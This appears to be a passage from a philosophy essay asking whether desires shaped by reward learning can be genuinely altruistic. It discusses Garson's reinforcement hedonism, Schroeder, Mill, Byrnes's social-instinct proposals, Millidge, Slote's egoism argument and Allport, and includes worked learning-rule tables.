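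These experiments fit premise 4 quite well. The value of a goal rose or fell because of what the rat felt when it encountered the goal again, and nothing suggests that the rat reasoned about its future feelings. People can also develop an aversion to a food even when they have concluded that something else made them ill, according to a textbook on learning quoted in *Preference vs Aversion*.

However, inferential hedonists can explain the rats too. They can suppose that the rat wanted a pleasant taste all along and believed that sugar water would provide one. The second taste then corrected this outdated belief. The philosopher Chandra Sripada pointed out to Garson that Dickinson's work is compatible with both kinds of hedonism. Garson agrees, but replies that there are independent reasons to reject inferential hedonism, chiefly an evolutionary argument from Sober and Wilson. If Dickinson's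 theory supports at least one kind of hedonism, and inferential hedonism is false, then the theory supports reinforcement hedonism.

This reply depends mostly on the evolutionary argument. It also doesn't consider that pleasure may be only one of several things that sustain desires, which would fit the rat results equally well. And the experiments concern food and drink. Dickinson's examples of what the bodily system responds to are things like poisoning, lack of food and body temperature. For the theory to cover Ana, her bodily system would also have to respond to how another person is doing, perhaps through the discomfort of seeing someone in pain. This seems likely enough, but experiments in which rats press a lever for sugar water can't show it.

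Seymour, Yoshida and Dolan (2009) argue in *Altruistic learning* that altruism comes directly from the way distinct human decision systems learn about rewards. They contrast this with the common opinion that apparent altruism is a miscalculation by an otherwise selfish person.

### Three objections to reinforcement hedonism

One objection is that a theory on which people can ultimately want anything shouldn't be called hedonism. Garson replies that hedonists have always thought that pleasure somehow underlies people's motives. Bentham wrote that pleasure and pain govern mankind, and they could do so by determining which desires survive as well as by being what people desire. Garson says the essential claim of hedonism is that people's desires for the welfare of others depend on the effect, or supposed effect, of those desires on their own pleasure, and would disappear without that link.

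Whether to call this view hedonism is partly a matter of words, but the label can mislead. Unlike psychological hedonism in its usual sense, reinforcement hedonism is not a form of egoism, and Garson accepts that people have ultimate desires for the welfare of others. LaFollette held a similar view and did not call it hedonism. A critic who agrees with Slote that dependence on reward matters can say so without using the label.

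The philosopher Armin Schulz raised a second worry, that the theory might be trivial. If "pleasure" just means whatever reinforces ultimate desires, then pleasure reinforces them by definition. Garson concedes that this has some merit, since he has no precise definition of pleasure and expects neuroscience to supply one. But he thinks the theory could turn out to be false. Drugs may keep an addict wanting them long after they have stopped giving much pleasure, which suggests that something other than pleasure could reinforce a desire. He also says that his view would be undermined if a single brain signal turned out to cause both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, with the pleasure itself playing no part in the strengthening.

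This reply shows that the theory isn't a tautology, but it makes the theory look more vulnerable. Some scientists already believe something close to what Garson describes, in which the common cause is dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. He knows this and considers the evidence inconclusive.

The third objection, which Garson calls probably the strongest, is that pleasure need not be the only thing that reinforces ultimate desires. A woman who assists the homeless may well lose the desire to do so if it always causes her pain, and the desire may grow if it brings her pleasure, but this doesn't show that nothing else could sustain it. Garson admits that he has no argument against other mechanisms and says the question is empirical. He argues instead that hedonists should welcome reinforcement hedonism because it keeps the intuitions that have always made hedonism attractive and avoids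 hedonism's main problems. That gives hedonists a reason to prefer it to their old view, but it gives others little reason to think it is true.

There is also some evidence on the other side. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) says that when animals discover how nourishing a new food is, its taste becomes only a little more or less pleasant, while a separate change in how much they want it is far larger. Researchers had expected the change in pleasantness to account for the whole effect. Robinson (2013) carried out an experiment with Kent Berridge in which the sudden appearance of a lever always signalled a squirt of very salty water in a rat's mouth. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* says that after injections made the rats feel short of salt, they went over to the lever almost at once and gnawed at it, although they had never enjoyed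 the salt water. This doesn't refute Dickinson, whose theory is about goals, because the rats' interest in the lever may belong to the reflex system. But it suggests that wanting can begin without any earlier pleasure.

The five-step argument requires that reward can strengthen a representation of someone's welfare. It doesn't need the word "only", and the reward signal doesn't have to be pleasure. If Garson is wrong about pleasure, the argument is unaffected, and Ana's desire might depend less on her feelings than he supposes.

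### Morillo and Schroeder on what Ana wants

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990 that people's ultimate desires are for reward events in their own brains, which they find intrinsically satisfying. If she was right, premise 2 is false. Her evidence, mostly from research on rats, suggested that the brain's "reward center", where motivation originates, is also its "pleasure center". She admitted that the idea was "highly speculative".

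If Morillo is right, Ana ultimately wants the event in her own brain that her neighbour's recovery causes. His recovery is a means to that event, even if she has never heard of such events and would be offended by the suggestion. A device that produced the same event directly would give her everything she ultimately wants. Ana and Marta would then differ only in how clearly they understood themselves.

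Timothy Schroeder replied in 2004 that later neuroscience, including Berridge's work on wanting and liking, casts serious doubt on Morillo's identification of reward with pleasure. He thought it more likely that the reward centre can indirectly activate the pleasure centre than that either is a centre for both reward and pleasure.

Morillo's conclusion would be doubtful even if she were right about the anatomy. Suppose the same piece of tissue did produce both reward and pleasure, and that nothing else could move a person to act. Events in Ana's brain could still drive her towards her neighbour's recovery, as the five-step argument supposes. Morillo also needs to show that those events are the object of Ana's desire, the thing she ultimately *wants*, and locating them in the brain doesn't show that.

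In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder argues instead that to want something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward. A reward, in his sense, is whatever triggers a specific sort of learning. Ana can represent her neighbour's being well, for instance by seeing him up and dressed. If that representation itself tends to set off the learning signal in her brain, then his being well is a reward for her, and on Schroeder's theory her wanting him to be well consists in this. Being moved to help him and feeling pleased when he improves are normal effects of the desire, but they aren't the desire itself.

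So the reward signal is part of what makes it true that Ana wants him to be well, not another thing she is trying to get. Marta also has a reward signal, but hers responds to the lift in her own mood, so she wants something for herself. Schroeder can therefore keep the difference between the two women, which Morillo's theory removes. This seems to me the main reason to prefer his account, since it doesn't assume that both women are selfish just because they have the same kind of reward system.

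But his account creates a difficulty about timing. If the news that her neighbour is better sets off Ana's learning signal by itself, then she already wants him to be well, so that reward can't be what first gave her the desire. Butler made a similar point about pleasure. Perhaps Ana mildly wanted her neighbour to recover before she first visited, as most people would. Or perhaps something else rewarded her at first, such as his thanks or conversation, and his recovery became a reward later because of its connection with these.

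In the second case, a rise in the estimated value, V, of his recovery isn't enough, because it might mean only that Ana has learned to expect his thanks when he is well. On Schroeder's theory, she wants his recovery for its own sake only if the recovery itself has come to produce the reward signal, r. Dickinson's theory seems to require less, since it gives a goal its own value, which experience can raise or lower. Anyone who accepts both Schroeder's theory and the five-step argument therefore has to explain how learning can change what Ana finds rewarding, as well as what she expects to lead to reward.

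## How a learner can come to value another's welfare for itself

Schroeder's theory requires that, for Ana, her neighbour's recovery become rewarding in itself. The simple learning rule doesn't explain how this could happen, because it takes the reward as given. But long before anyone wrote down the rule, philosophers had an account of how a means can become an end.

### Mill on money and virtue

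John Stuart Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* (1863) is money, which he thinks is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People first want it for what it will buy, but it brings so many pleasures that they come to associate it with pleasure, and some end up wanting the money itself. Mill points out that the desire to own money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires for what it buys fade. A miser of eighty may no longer care about food, clothes or travel and yet be keener on his savings than he was at thirty. If he had wanted money only to spend it, he should have lost interest in it as he stopped wanting things to buy.

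Mill explains the love of virtue in the same way. He thinks people originally want to be good only because it brings them pleasure and, especially, protects them from pain. Through association they can come to want virtue "disinterestedly", without looking to any end beyond it. He recommends teaching people to be good by getting them to associate doing right with pleasure and doing wrong with pain. Mill thinks this kind of training can produce an unselfish motive, whereas defenders of the old argument for egoism cited it as proof that kindness is selfish.

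He then seems to take this back by saying that people who want virtue for its own sake want it as "part of happiness", and that nobody desires anything except happiness. This could mean that Ana wants her own happiness and sees her neighbour's recovery as one ingredient of it. That would be a form of inferential hedonism, since Garson's definition includes the belief that something is part of one's pleasure. But Mill may be making a claim about what desire is. He writes that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact". In that case, calling the recovery part of Ana's happiness only means that the thought of it pleases her, and she can still want the recovery itself. This reading fits better with his remark that people don't want music as a means to some collective thing called happiness.

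So association may be able to create a new ultimate desire, but the miser example shows that the desire needn't be for anything worthwhile. What Ana comes to want depends on what she associates with pleasure, and an afternoon visit includes many things she could associate with it. She might come to want his recovery for its own sake, or the walk over, or hearing him tell his sister how kind she is.

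### What the learning rule adds

The learning rule makes this problem more precise. Earlier, the value V belonged to the act of visiting. Suppose instead that it belongs to the thought "the neighbour is better", that Ana finds him a little better on each visit, and that each visit brings a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value rises like this:

| Visit | Value before | Prediction error | Change (0.2 × error) | Value after |
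|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

After five visits, the thought of him being better has about two thirds of the value this reward could give it. If Ana's choices follow such values, she will now help him in other ways, such as finding him a better doctor.

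But the 0.67 doesn't show that she has an ultimate desire for his recovery. If all of the reward came from his thanks, and he thanked her every time, the five values would be the same.

Rescorla and Wagner's full model shows how further experience could separate the two cases. The learner compares the reward with the combined value of everything present, so things that occur together share the credit. If "he is better" and "he thanks me" are both present on the first five visits, each ends up with a value of about 0.46. On the next five visits he is better but asleep, so he doesn't thank her. If the reward arrives anyway, the value of his being better rises to about 0.82. If it doesn't, because the reward had come from his thanks all along, the value falls to about 0.15.

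If Ana's experience is varied enough, she will come to value whatever the reward actually comes with. This makes Mill's miser harder to explain. If spending has stopped bringing him reward, he should come to value his money less, unless his savings reward him in some other way, perhaps by making him feel safe. And Ana's concern for her neighbour should last only if she keeps getting reward when he is better, whether or not he thanks her.

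### Habits of cooperation

Learning may not correct everything, though. Seymour and colleagues hypothesize that the brain's ways of learning carry helpful behaviour into situations where it doesn't benefit the helper. They use "altruism" roughly as economists do, to mean helping that leaves the helper worse off with no prospect of a return, as when someone cooperates with an anonymous stranger she will never meet again.

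Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a moderate reward, and if both defect, each gets a small one. If only one defects, she gets a large reward and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting. Over many rounds, both do better if they keep cooperating, so a selfish player who thinks ahead will cooperate if she expects the other to do the same.

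This takes a lot of thought, because she has to predict what the other player will do, which depends on what he predicts about her. Once cooperating has reliably brought her rewards, she can cooperate out of habit instead. This kind of game might trigger the habit, in which case she will also cooperate with strangers who play it. Or this particular person might trigger it, in which case she will cooperate with him even in a game where she would gain by cheating him.

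Some evidence supports such a carry-over. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, describe an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players whose version rewarded cooperation were afterwards more generous in a series of one-off games than players whose version rewarded defection. But Gęsiarz and Crockett point out that habits usually belong to a particular action in a particular situation, and general kindness is much broader. Seymour and colleagues themselves called the evidence for social habits largely indirect.

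Even if the hypothesis is correct, a habit of cooperating isn't a desire for anyone's welfare, since a habit has no goal. Balleine and Dickinson's method of making rats averse to sugar water can also reveal habits. According to Gęsiarz and Crockett, a rat with little training will then stop pressing the lever, but a rat with extensive training will keep pressing it even though it no longer wants the water. Similarly, a person who helps out of habit will probably keep helping when it no longer does any good.

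Crumpler and Grossman gave people money that they could keep or donate to a charity, and told them that the experimenter would adjust his own donation so that the charity got $10 in total whatever they gave. People still gave away about 20% of their money. Tonin and Vlassopoulos later found a smaller effect when they controlled for the possibility that people wanted to save the experimenter money.

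Economists use the term "warm glow" for the good feeling people get from the act of giving. Gęsiarz and Crockett speculate that giving for the warm glow and pressing the lever for unwanted water come from the same process, in which repeated reward makes an action valuable in itself. This is similar to Mill's idea of a means becoming an end, but the end here is giving, and someone with an ultimate desire to give may have no ultimate desire for the recipient to benefit. A person acting purely from habit may have no relevant desire at all, as Mill recognised when he wrote that the will to do something can outlive the desire that produced it.

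### Learning kindness by watching

Seymour and colleagues also think that people can learn altruism by watching others. The simplest way is to copy what successful people do in a given situation. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence for one version of this, in which seeing someone else choose an action works somewhat like being rewarded for it. But copying an action, like acting from habit, doesn't involve picturing its outcome. For example, a child who says "get well soon" because adults say it in hospitals may not yet want anyone to get well.

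An observer can also try to work out the other person's goal. Suppose a boy, Leo, spends his summer in his aunt's shop. She takes trouble over every customer, mostly because happy customers come back, but Leo goes home in August and never sees them return. He sees only that she is kind and that customers leave happy. He may conclude that she is kind simply to make them happy, and then adopt that goal himself.

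Seymour and colleagues describe the same thing in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A skilled player keeps her partner happy because a happy partner will cooperate later. An observer who doesn't see the later rounds may think the player's goal is her partner's happiness. Of the ways of learning they discuss, this one most clearly produces other-regarding content, because the observer comes to represent another person's happiness as a goal.

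Whether Leo's desire is *ultimate* depends on what he infers. If he thinks that making people happy must be how one succeeds in life, his desire is instrumental. Seymour and colleagues sometimes describe the observer this way, as learning that another person's happiness predicts success. But Leo may have no such theory and may simply come to see customers' happiness as worth bringing about. In that case his desire is ultimate, even though he was wrong about his aunt.

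This is a plausible story about how some people become kind, but the 2009 paper describes learning by observation in games as hardly explored. The story also doesn't fully explain why the desire lasts. If Leo opens a shop in a tourist town, where customers never come back, he will have plenty of chances to learn that kindness isn't rewarded. The paper replies that learning from others is a good strategy on average, because people mostly deal with the same people repeatedly. That could explain why evolution kept this way of learning, but not why Leo would stay kind after ten years of serving tourists.

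### Byrnes on drives and desires

So it still matters where the reward comes from, and one possible source is relief. According to the 2023 review *Why help others?*, helping starts with emotional contagion, in which one person catches another's distress. If something the first person does happens to help, the result can reinforce the behaviour. But Ana's reward would then be the end of her own distress, and she might learn to value feeling calm rather than her neighbour's welfare.

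Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, has proposed a more detailed answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and in follow-up posts from 2025. He defines two terms:

- An innate drive is an inborn circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, deep in the brain, that issues reward in certain conditions, such as eating when hungry.
- A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward arrived. The brain gives the concept credit for the reward, and the person then finds it good and motivating as an end in itself. Byrnes gives world peace and a nap as examples.

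He adds that a desire lasts only if it matches a real pattern in the rewards, and that people otherwise unlearn it quickly. The neighbour's recovery lost its value for Ana in this way when the reward turned out to depend on his thanks. She will keep wanting him to be well only if some drive keeps producing reward when he is.

Byrnes thinks people have such a drive. It gives Ana what he calls "Sympathy Reward", which is positive when a friend or someone she admires seems happy and negative when that person seems to be suffering. The effect is stronger for people who seem important to her. If she sees someone as an enemy, the sign flips and his suffering becomes rewarding. Byrnes therefore thinks compassion and spite come from the same circuit.

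The difficulty is how an inborn circuit could respond to another person's happiness. Everything Ana knows about her neighbour is something she learned during her life, and her genes can't contain the concept "he has finished his soup". Byrnes suggests roughly the following steps:

1. Inborn detectors respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face or a voice, and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about somebody".
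2. This signal briefly turns Ana's attention away from her own bodily feelings.
3. While she isn't attending to them, any feeling that her cortex represents is probably the one she imagines him having.
4. The inborn circuit therefore treats that feeling as his, and issues positive or negative reward depending on whether she sees him as a friend.

### The spider behind the sofa

Ana can also care about her neighbour when he isn't nearby. Byrnes uses spiders to explain how a drive might work at a distance. The brainstem can detect a large spider in view, at least roughly, from its shape and movement. It has no direct way to detect a spider that Ana can't see but believes is behind the sofa. Both spiders may be dangerous, so it would be useful for her to dislike both situations.

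The resemblance between the two situations helps only at first, because learning wears away its effect. Suppose that seeing a spider brings a reward of −1, and that the resemblance gives the thought of the hidden spider a starting value of −0.6. The drive doesn't respond to hidden spiders, so the reward while the spider is out of sight is 0. The learning rule therefore moves the value of the hidden spider a fifth of the way towards 0 each time. After ten such occasions the value is about −0.06, and Ana has in effect learned to deal with spiders by closing her eyes.

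The resemblance would have to affect the reward itself. Byrnes proposes that another part of the brain learns to predict the brainstem's reaction from what Ana is thinking, and that its prediction can set off the reaction. The thought of the hidden spider then brings a real negative reward, say −0.6, leaving no error to correct. In his sketch, this predictor learns only while she pays attention to what she sees, so imagining spiders doesn't teach it to stop predicting the reaction.

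Byrnes calls this generalisation "upstream" of the reward signal because it happens before the brain issues the reward. "Downstream" generalisation changes only what the learner expects, which later rewards can correct.

Suppose the neighbour's sister phones Ana to say he has walked to the shop for the first time in months. Ana can't see him smile. If generalisation were only downstream, the news might please her at first because it resembles seeing him happy, but after enough calls with no reward, such news would stop pleasing her. If generalisation is also upstream, the news is itself rewarding, and she can go on caring about how he is doing when she isn't there.

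This would largely solve the timing problem. Ana doesn't need to want her neighbour's recovery before it can reward her, because an inborn circuit already responds to signs that he is happy. Through learning, other things, such as news from his sister, come to trigger the reward too, and Ana acquires the particular desire that he recover. She had to learn that desire because the circuit contains nothing about this man or his illness, which is a reply to a critic who may say that evolution supplied the altruism here and learning contributed little.

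However, sympathy may not be Ana's main source of reward. Byrnes notices that people often feel better than usual after relieving someone's suffering, not just less bad. He thinks sympathy explains only the relief, and that the rest comes from what he calls "Approval Reward", the pleasure people feel when those they like think well of them. Much of Ana's good feeling after her visits might therefore come from her neighbour's opinion of her. She might then learn to want his good opinion, his recovery, or both. Sympathy also depends on how he *seems* to be doing, so she could escape its negative rewards by looking away.

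### How firm the proposal is

Byrnes regards the inborn detectors and the predictors as well established. He is fairly confident about the steps involving attention and imagined feelings, but calls his specific circuits for compassion and other social motives much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the signal for thinking about another person might be. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the version he posted in May, still only sketches an answer.

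He also doubts that ordinary psychology experiments could settle the matter, because he thinks he could explain almost any result after the fact. So much of the case for his account depends on how well it fits with other things scientists believe about the brain.

There is more direct evidence that another's reward can drive learning. When a cue already fully predicts a reward, an animal learns little about a second cue that appears alongside it, because there is no prediction error. The 2020 study *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* found that a reward to another rat can restore this learning. The other rat's reward therefore seems to affect learning much as the animal's own would.

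Kwak, Pearson and Huettel (2014), in *Differential Reward Learning for Self and Others Predicts Self-Reported Altruism*, had people choose from decks of cards that paid different amounts to themselves and to a charity. The people who learned relatively well which decks paid the charity also reported being more likely to help others outside the laboratory. This fits the view that some people find others' gains rewarding. But a person might learn which decks help the charity because she likes to think of herself as generous, so her learning doesn't show what she ultimately wants.

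### Does empathy arise by default?

Some people think no special drive is needed. Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that a brain like ours will tend to produce empathy even if all its inborn rewards are selfish, though he calls the argument "pretty speculative".

A brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it has to estimate the reward for new situations from similar ones it has been in. Millidge calls the part that makes these estimates a learned reward model. Its estimates depend on how the brain represents each situation, and Millidge thinks that "I am in pain" and "he is in pain" will have similar representations because both use the concept of pain. Keeping the two completely separate would require two versions of every such concept, which would take about twice the space to store and twice the experience to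 learn. So the reward model may treat another person's pain as bad because it resembles one's own.

Millidge thinks this explains why people feel more empathy for those like them, and more for apes than for animals more distantly related to us. On his view, Ana could have cared a little about her neighbour from the start, simply because she knows what it is like to be ill and alone.

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replies that resemblance between one's own situation and another's is not enough to make a learner value the other's welfare. Tofu and feta look alike, but adults who like tofu don't automatically like feta, because they have tasted both and formed a separate opinion of each. Similarly, Byrnes tastes tofu and gets full when he eats it, but not when his friend Ahmed does. A brain that can tell tofu from feta can surely tell these two situations apart, and it will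 learn that only his own eating brings the reward.

In the terms of the spider example, Millidge's empathy is downstream of the reward signal. Ana may at first expect something good when her neighbour eats a meal, because it resembles eating one herself. But her own stomach stays empty, so the prediction error is negative and the value she assigns to her neighbour's eating falls. Byrnes thinks this kind of spillover would last minutes at most, far too short to explain why people make drastic changes to their lives for others.

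Byrnes concedes that a baby who likes being hugged may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get a hug, before learning that it isn't the same. He also concedes that the concepts of one's own and another's happiness still overlap after this motive has gone, since thinking about anyone's happiness uses some of the same neurons. His own account needs this overlap, because the inborn circuit has to detect the feelings Ana imagines her neighbour having.

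Millidge accepts that people often lose empathy with experience, and that repeatedly seeing strong emotions makes them less sensitive. To explain why empathy sometimes lasts, he suggests that the brain detects whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issues a real positive or negative reward. But this comes close to Byrnes's view, because the empathy that arises by default now needs a further mechanism to turn it into reward.

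A commenter on Byrnes's post tried to do without such a mechanism. He suggested that the young of very social animals depend on others so heavily that others' well-being does predict their own. The spillover would then usually be correct, so learning would not tend to remove it. Byrnes answered that people drop most of what they learn in childhood once their situation changes. As a boy he wasn't allowed to drive, but he stopped thinking of driving as forbidden once he was old enough. If children cared about their parents' health only because they depended on them, they should stop caring soon after they can support themselves.

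Byrnes's argument seems stronger on lasting concern for others, although the learning rule is much simpler than a brain, and real corrections may be slower and less complete. Some of the spillover might also survive where corrections are rare, as when Ana reads about a flood in a country she will never visit. But she sees her neighbour several times a week, so she has had many chances to learn that his dinner doesn't fill her up. If she still cares whether he eats, the reward she gets when he does probably comes from something other than confusing him with herself.

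## Whether a desire that needs continued reward is selfish

Ana's concern for her neighbour seems to last only while something keeps rewarding her when he does well. The learning rule implies this, and Byrnes thinks much the same about desires in general. So a critic may grant that she wants his recovery for its own sake and still call the desire selfish, because she would lose it if it stopped being rewarded. *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (Slote, 1964) develops an argument of this kind.

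### Slote's argument

Slote relied on the learning theories of Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner, behaviourists who explained what people and animals do by the rewards that had followed similar behaviour. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have a few unlearned drives, such as hunger, thirst, sleep and sex, and these are basically selfish.
2. They acquire all their other motives through the rewards of these drives, which psychologists call primary rewards.
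3. Every acquired motive remains functionally dependent on primary rewards, so it dies out if they stop.
4. People keep up a sacrifice only if it generally brings them a primary reward that they rank above what they give up.
5. So nobody is altruistic.

The first two premises would not be enough. Slote holds that a selfish origin alone doesn't prove that a desire is selfish, and that to assume it does is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a thing by where it came from. If a woman took up chess only to impress a man, and still plays thirty years after he left her, it doesn't follow that she is still trying to impress him.

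Premise 3 avoids this fallacy because it is about the present. Under this premise, a motive still needs primary rewards, at least now and then, however long ago the person acquired it.

Slote added premise 4 because of cases like that of a poor mother who makes sacrifices for her children. Her devotion might die out without any primary reward, yet she might still give up far more than she got back. It would be strange to call her selfish for regularly making herself worse off, even if her devotion needed a little reward to last. Premise 4 rules this case out. Under it, many of her sacrifices may bring her nothing, but if she keeps making them, they generally bring her something she ranks higher than what she gave up.

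This is hard to believe if the primary rewards are only things like food, drink and sleep, since a poor mother is likely to go without these. An egoist could also count relief from worry, or the pleasure of a child's affection, as primary rewards. That would make premise 4 more plausible, but it would lengthen the list of basic drives and make it much harder to find a sacrifice that brought no primary reward.

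Slote claimed only that such a theory may well be true, which would leave egoism "an open empirical issue". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he appears to have rejected egoism in his later work, and psychologists have since largely abandoned behaviourism. But premise 3 could be true even if behaviourism is false, because the idea that learned values follow reward is still common.

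Premise 1 now looks weaker. If people have an inborn drive that rewards them when a friend is happy, as Byrnes thinks, at least one primary reward depends on how someone else is doing. Ana's concern could depend entirely on primary rewards without depending on anything like hunger or thirst.

### If the reward stops

After five visits, the thought of the neighbour being better had a value of 0.67 for Ana. Suppose all her reward had come from his thanks. From the sixth visit on, he keeps getting better but becomes irritable and never thanks her. The reward drops to 0, and the value falls by a fifth with each visit.

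Now suppose that only half of the reward had come from his thanks and the other half from an inborn drive that responds to his being better. When the thanks stop, she still gets a reward of 0.5 on each visit.

| Visits since the thanks stopped | Value if the reward is 0 | Value if a drive still yields 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
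| 10 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

In the first case her concern has almost gone after ten visits. In the second it settles at 0.5, the reward she still gets.

On the day of her fifth visit, the two cases looked the same. The thought of his recovery had the same value in both, and it led her to look for the same doctor. It would be odd if his becoming irritable in the sixth week determined what she had wanted in the fifth, so the first outcome seems a poor reason to say that she wanted thanks all along.

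What happens later can still be evidence of what Ana wanted. Perhaps she wanted to be thanked and thought of his recovery as a way of getting thanks. Or perhaps she wanted him to recover, and the thanks kept that desire going. Her concern would fade either way, but only the Ana who wanted thanks should lose interest as soon as she heard that they had ended, as with the doctor's news about the medicine.

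The second column shows only that his thanks weren't her whole reward, so it doesn't prove her unselfish either. The remaining 0.5 might come from feeling important, and she might have come to want that feeling.

On Schroeder's theory, if his thanks produced all of the reward signal, she never wanted the recovery for its own sake. But this conclusion depends on where the reward came from on the fifth visit. It would be the same if he had kept thanking her for the rest of his life and her concern had never faded.

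### What a desire needs and what it is for

The egoist wants to infer "this desire is for the reward" from "this desire would fade without reward". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism rejects psychological egoism, but it seems to accept something like this inference. It says that egoists could in principle make their case by showing that a person's other desires don't last long once they lose their connection to that person's own welfare. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats functionally dependent motives as merely instrumental.

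This concedes too much. An instrumental desire depends on a belief about what satisfying it will bring, but premise 3 is not about Ana's beliefs. A desire could need continued reward even if she has no idea that it does.

Beliefs can also depend on one thing and be about another. Ana believes that the bakery on her neighbour's street opens at seven because she has often seen it open then. If she found it shut at seven every morning for a fortnight, she would stop believing this. Her belief depends on her evidence, but it is about the bakery. Her desires depend on sleep in a similar way. If she went three nights without sleep, she would stop caring for a while about her neighbour, her job and her holiday, but her desires about them were not desires for sleep.

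A condition for having a desire is something that must be true for a person to keep having it. Reward can be a condition for Ana's desire even though the content of that desire, what she wants, is her neighbour's recovery.

A critic could object that sleep is a poor comparison, because people need it for all their desires, whereas reward supports this desire in particular. The bakery is a better comparison because evidence also supports particular beliefs. But the critic could reply that evidence is a good reason to believe something, while being thanked is no reason to want a man to be well.

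That seems right, but beliefs can also depend on bad reasons. Suppose a father believes that his son is a gifted violinist, and would drop the belief if it stopped pleasing him. The belief is still about the boy's playing, and it is false if the boy plays badly, however pleased the father is. Similarly, a desire that depends on thanks may have a poor basis, but it is still unfulfilled if the neighbour gets worse.

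If needing continued reward showed that a desire is really for the reward, the same would be true of many desires that have nothing to do with altruism. Homer stopped wanting his chocolate bar when it stopped tasting good to him, so by the egoist's reasoning he never wanted the chocolate itself.

Some conditions do belong to the content of a desire. Ana might want her neighbour to be well *as long as he is grateful*, and not care what happens to him otherwise. Or she might want him to be well unconditionally, but with a desire that would fade without his gratitude. Suppose she knows from experience that she loses interest in ungrateful people, so while she still cares, she pays a nurse a year in advance to look after him once she stops coming. This makes sense if she wants him to be well and doesn't trust herself to keep wanting it, but little sense if his gratitude is part of what she wants.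 A hedonist can still say that paying the nurse makes her feel good today, so the case doesn't prove altruism, but it does show that a person can want something for a time when she will no longer want it.

### A concern that vanishes when it stops paying

The critic has a point, though, because a concern that ends when the rewards stop seems a poor sort of concern. Suppose the neighbour finds out that Ana would have stopped caring about him by the winter if he had been short with her. He would probably be hurt. She could tell him that her desire really was for his welfare while it lasted, but this wouldn't be much comfort. People want friends who will stay when they are dull and bad-tempered, as sick people often are.

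The complaint seems fair, but it is about how reliable the concern is. A man who pretends to be devoted to his aunt for twenty years because he wants her house is far more reliable than a woman who cares about a friend for one summer, gives him a kidney, and then drifts away. Yet all the man wants is the house. So lasting is not enough to make a desire unselfish, and it is probably not necessary either.

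What the concern depends on also matters. If Ana's concern depends on being thanked, her neighbour has reason to feel let down, since he has to keep earning it. If it depends on a drive that rewards her whenever he is happy, he learns only that she would stop caring about him if his happiness stopped rewarding her. Few people would be surprised by this or mind it in a friend.

### Allport and the motives that outlive their rewards

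Other psychologists doubted premise 3. Long before Slote, Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer need them, as a full-grown tree no longer needs its seed. One of his examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and is now a rich banker, but longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when it would pay better.

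His most relevant example is a reluctant mother. At first she is indifferent to her baby, or even hates it, but she looks after it because she fears the law and the neighbours' opinion, or hopes that the child will support her when she is old. With practice she comes to love it. The child grows up to be a criminal who costs her money, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him. None of her first motives applies any more, "yet she sticks to him".

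Allport concluded that egoism was either "a callow and superficial philosophy of behavior" or a redundancy. He thought children start out completely selfish and would stay that way if their motives couldn't change.

William McDougall, who traced all motives to instincts, raised a good objection to this kind of view. If a means can become a motive in its own right, the skills people practise most should become their strongest motives, but adults don't usually walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. Learners are keen to drive, for example, while experienced drivers just want to get somewhere. Interests like art, science and love last because nobody ever finishes with them. This would explain why a mother's love can last for life, but it is less clear what should happen to Ana's desire once her neighbour is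 well.

The examples show that motives can outlive the rewards that started them. But Slote's theory is that motives can't outlive all primary rewards, and the reluctant mother may have found new ones. Perhaps an inborn drive rewards her whenever her son is happy, even if he is happy because he has just spent her money. The banker may enjoy thinking about the sea, which is how Garson would explain his case.

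Allport's animal evidence is also weak because the behaviors he cites may be habits, which a rat can keep without wanting anything from them. In some of his examples, rats that learned to do something while hungry often kept doing it when full. In another, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid. A month later the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, though a microscope showed no remaining irritation.

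Even if Allport was right, autonomy wouldn't make a desire altruistic. Mill's miser may love his money without needing any further reward, and he does no one else any good. Autonomy would refute premise 3, which is one way to answer Slote, but someone who distinguishes what a desire depends on from what is desired doesn't need to refute that premise.

### Why extinction is hard to test

Psychologists call the fading of a learned response after its reward stops extinction. Researchers can test for it fairly easily in a rat by disconnecting the lever, but they can't remove every possible reward for Ana's concern for her neighbour. If he stopped thanking her, his sister might still admire her, Ana might admire herself, and she could enjoy imagining him well. If her concern survived, an egoist could always suggest some reward that the researchers had missed.

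If her concern seemed to fade, the result would be just as unclear, because she might still want him to get well even though she had stopped visiting.

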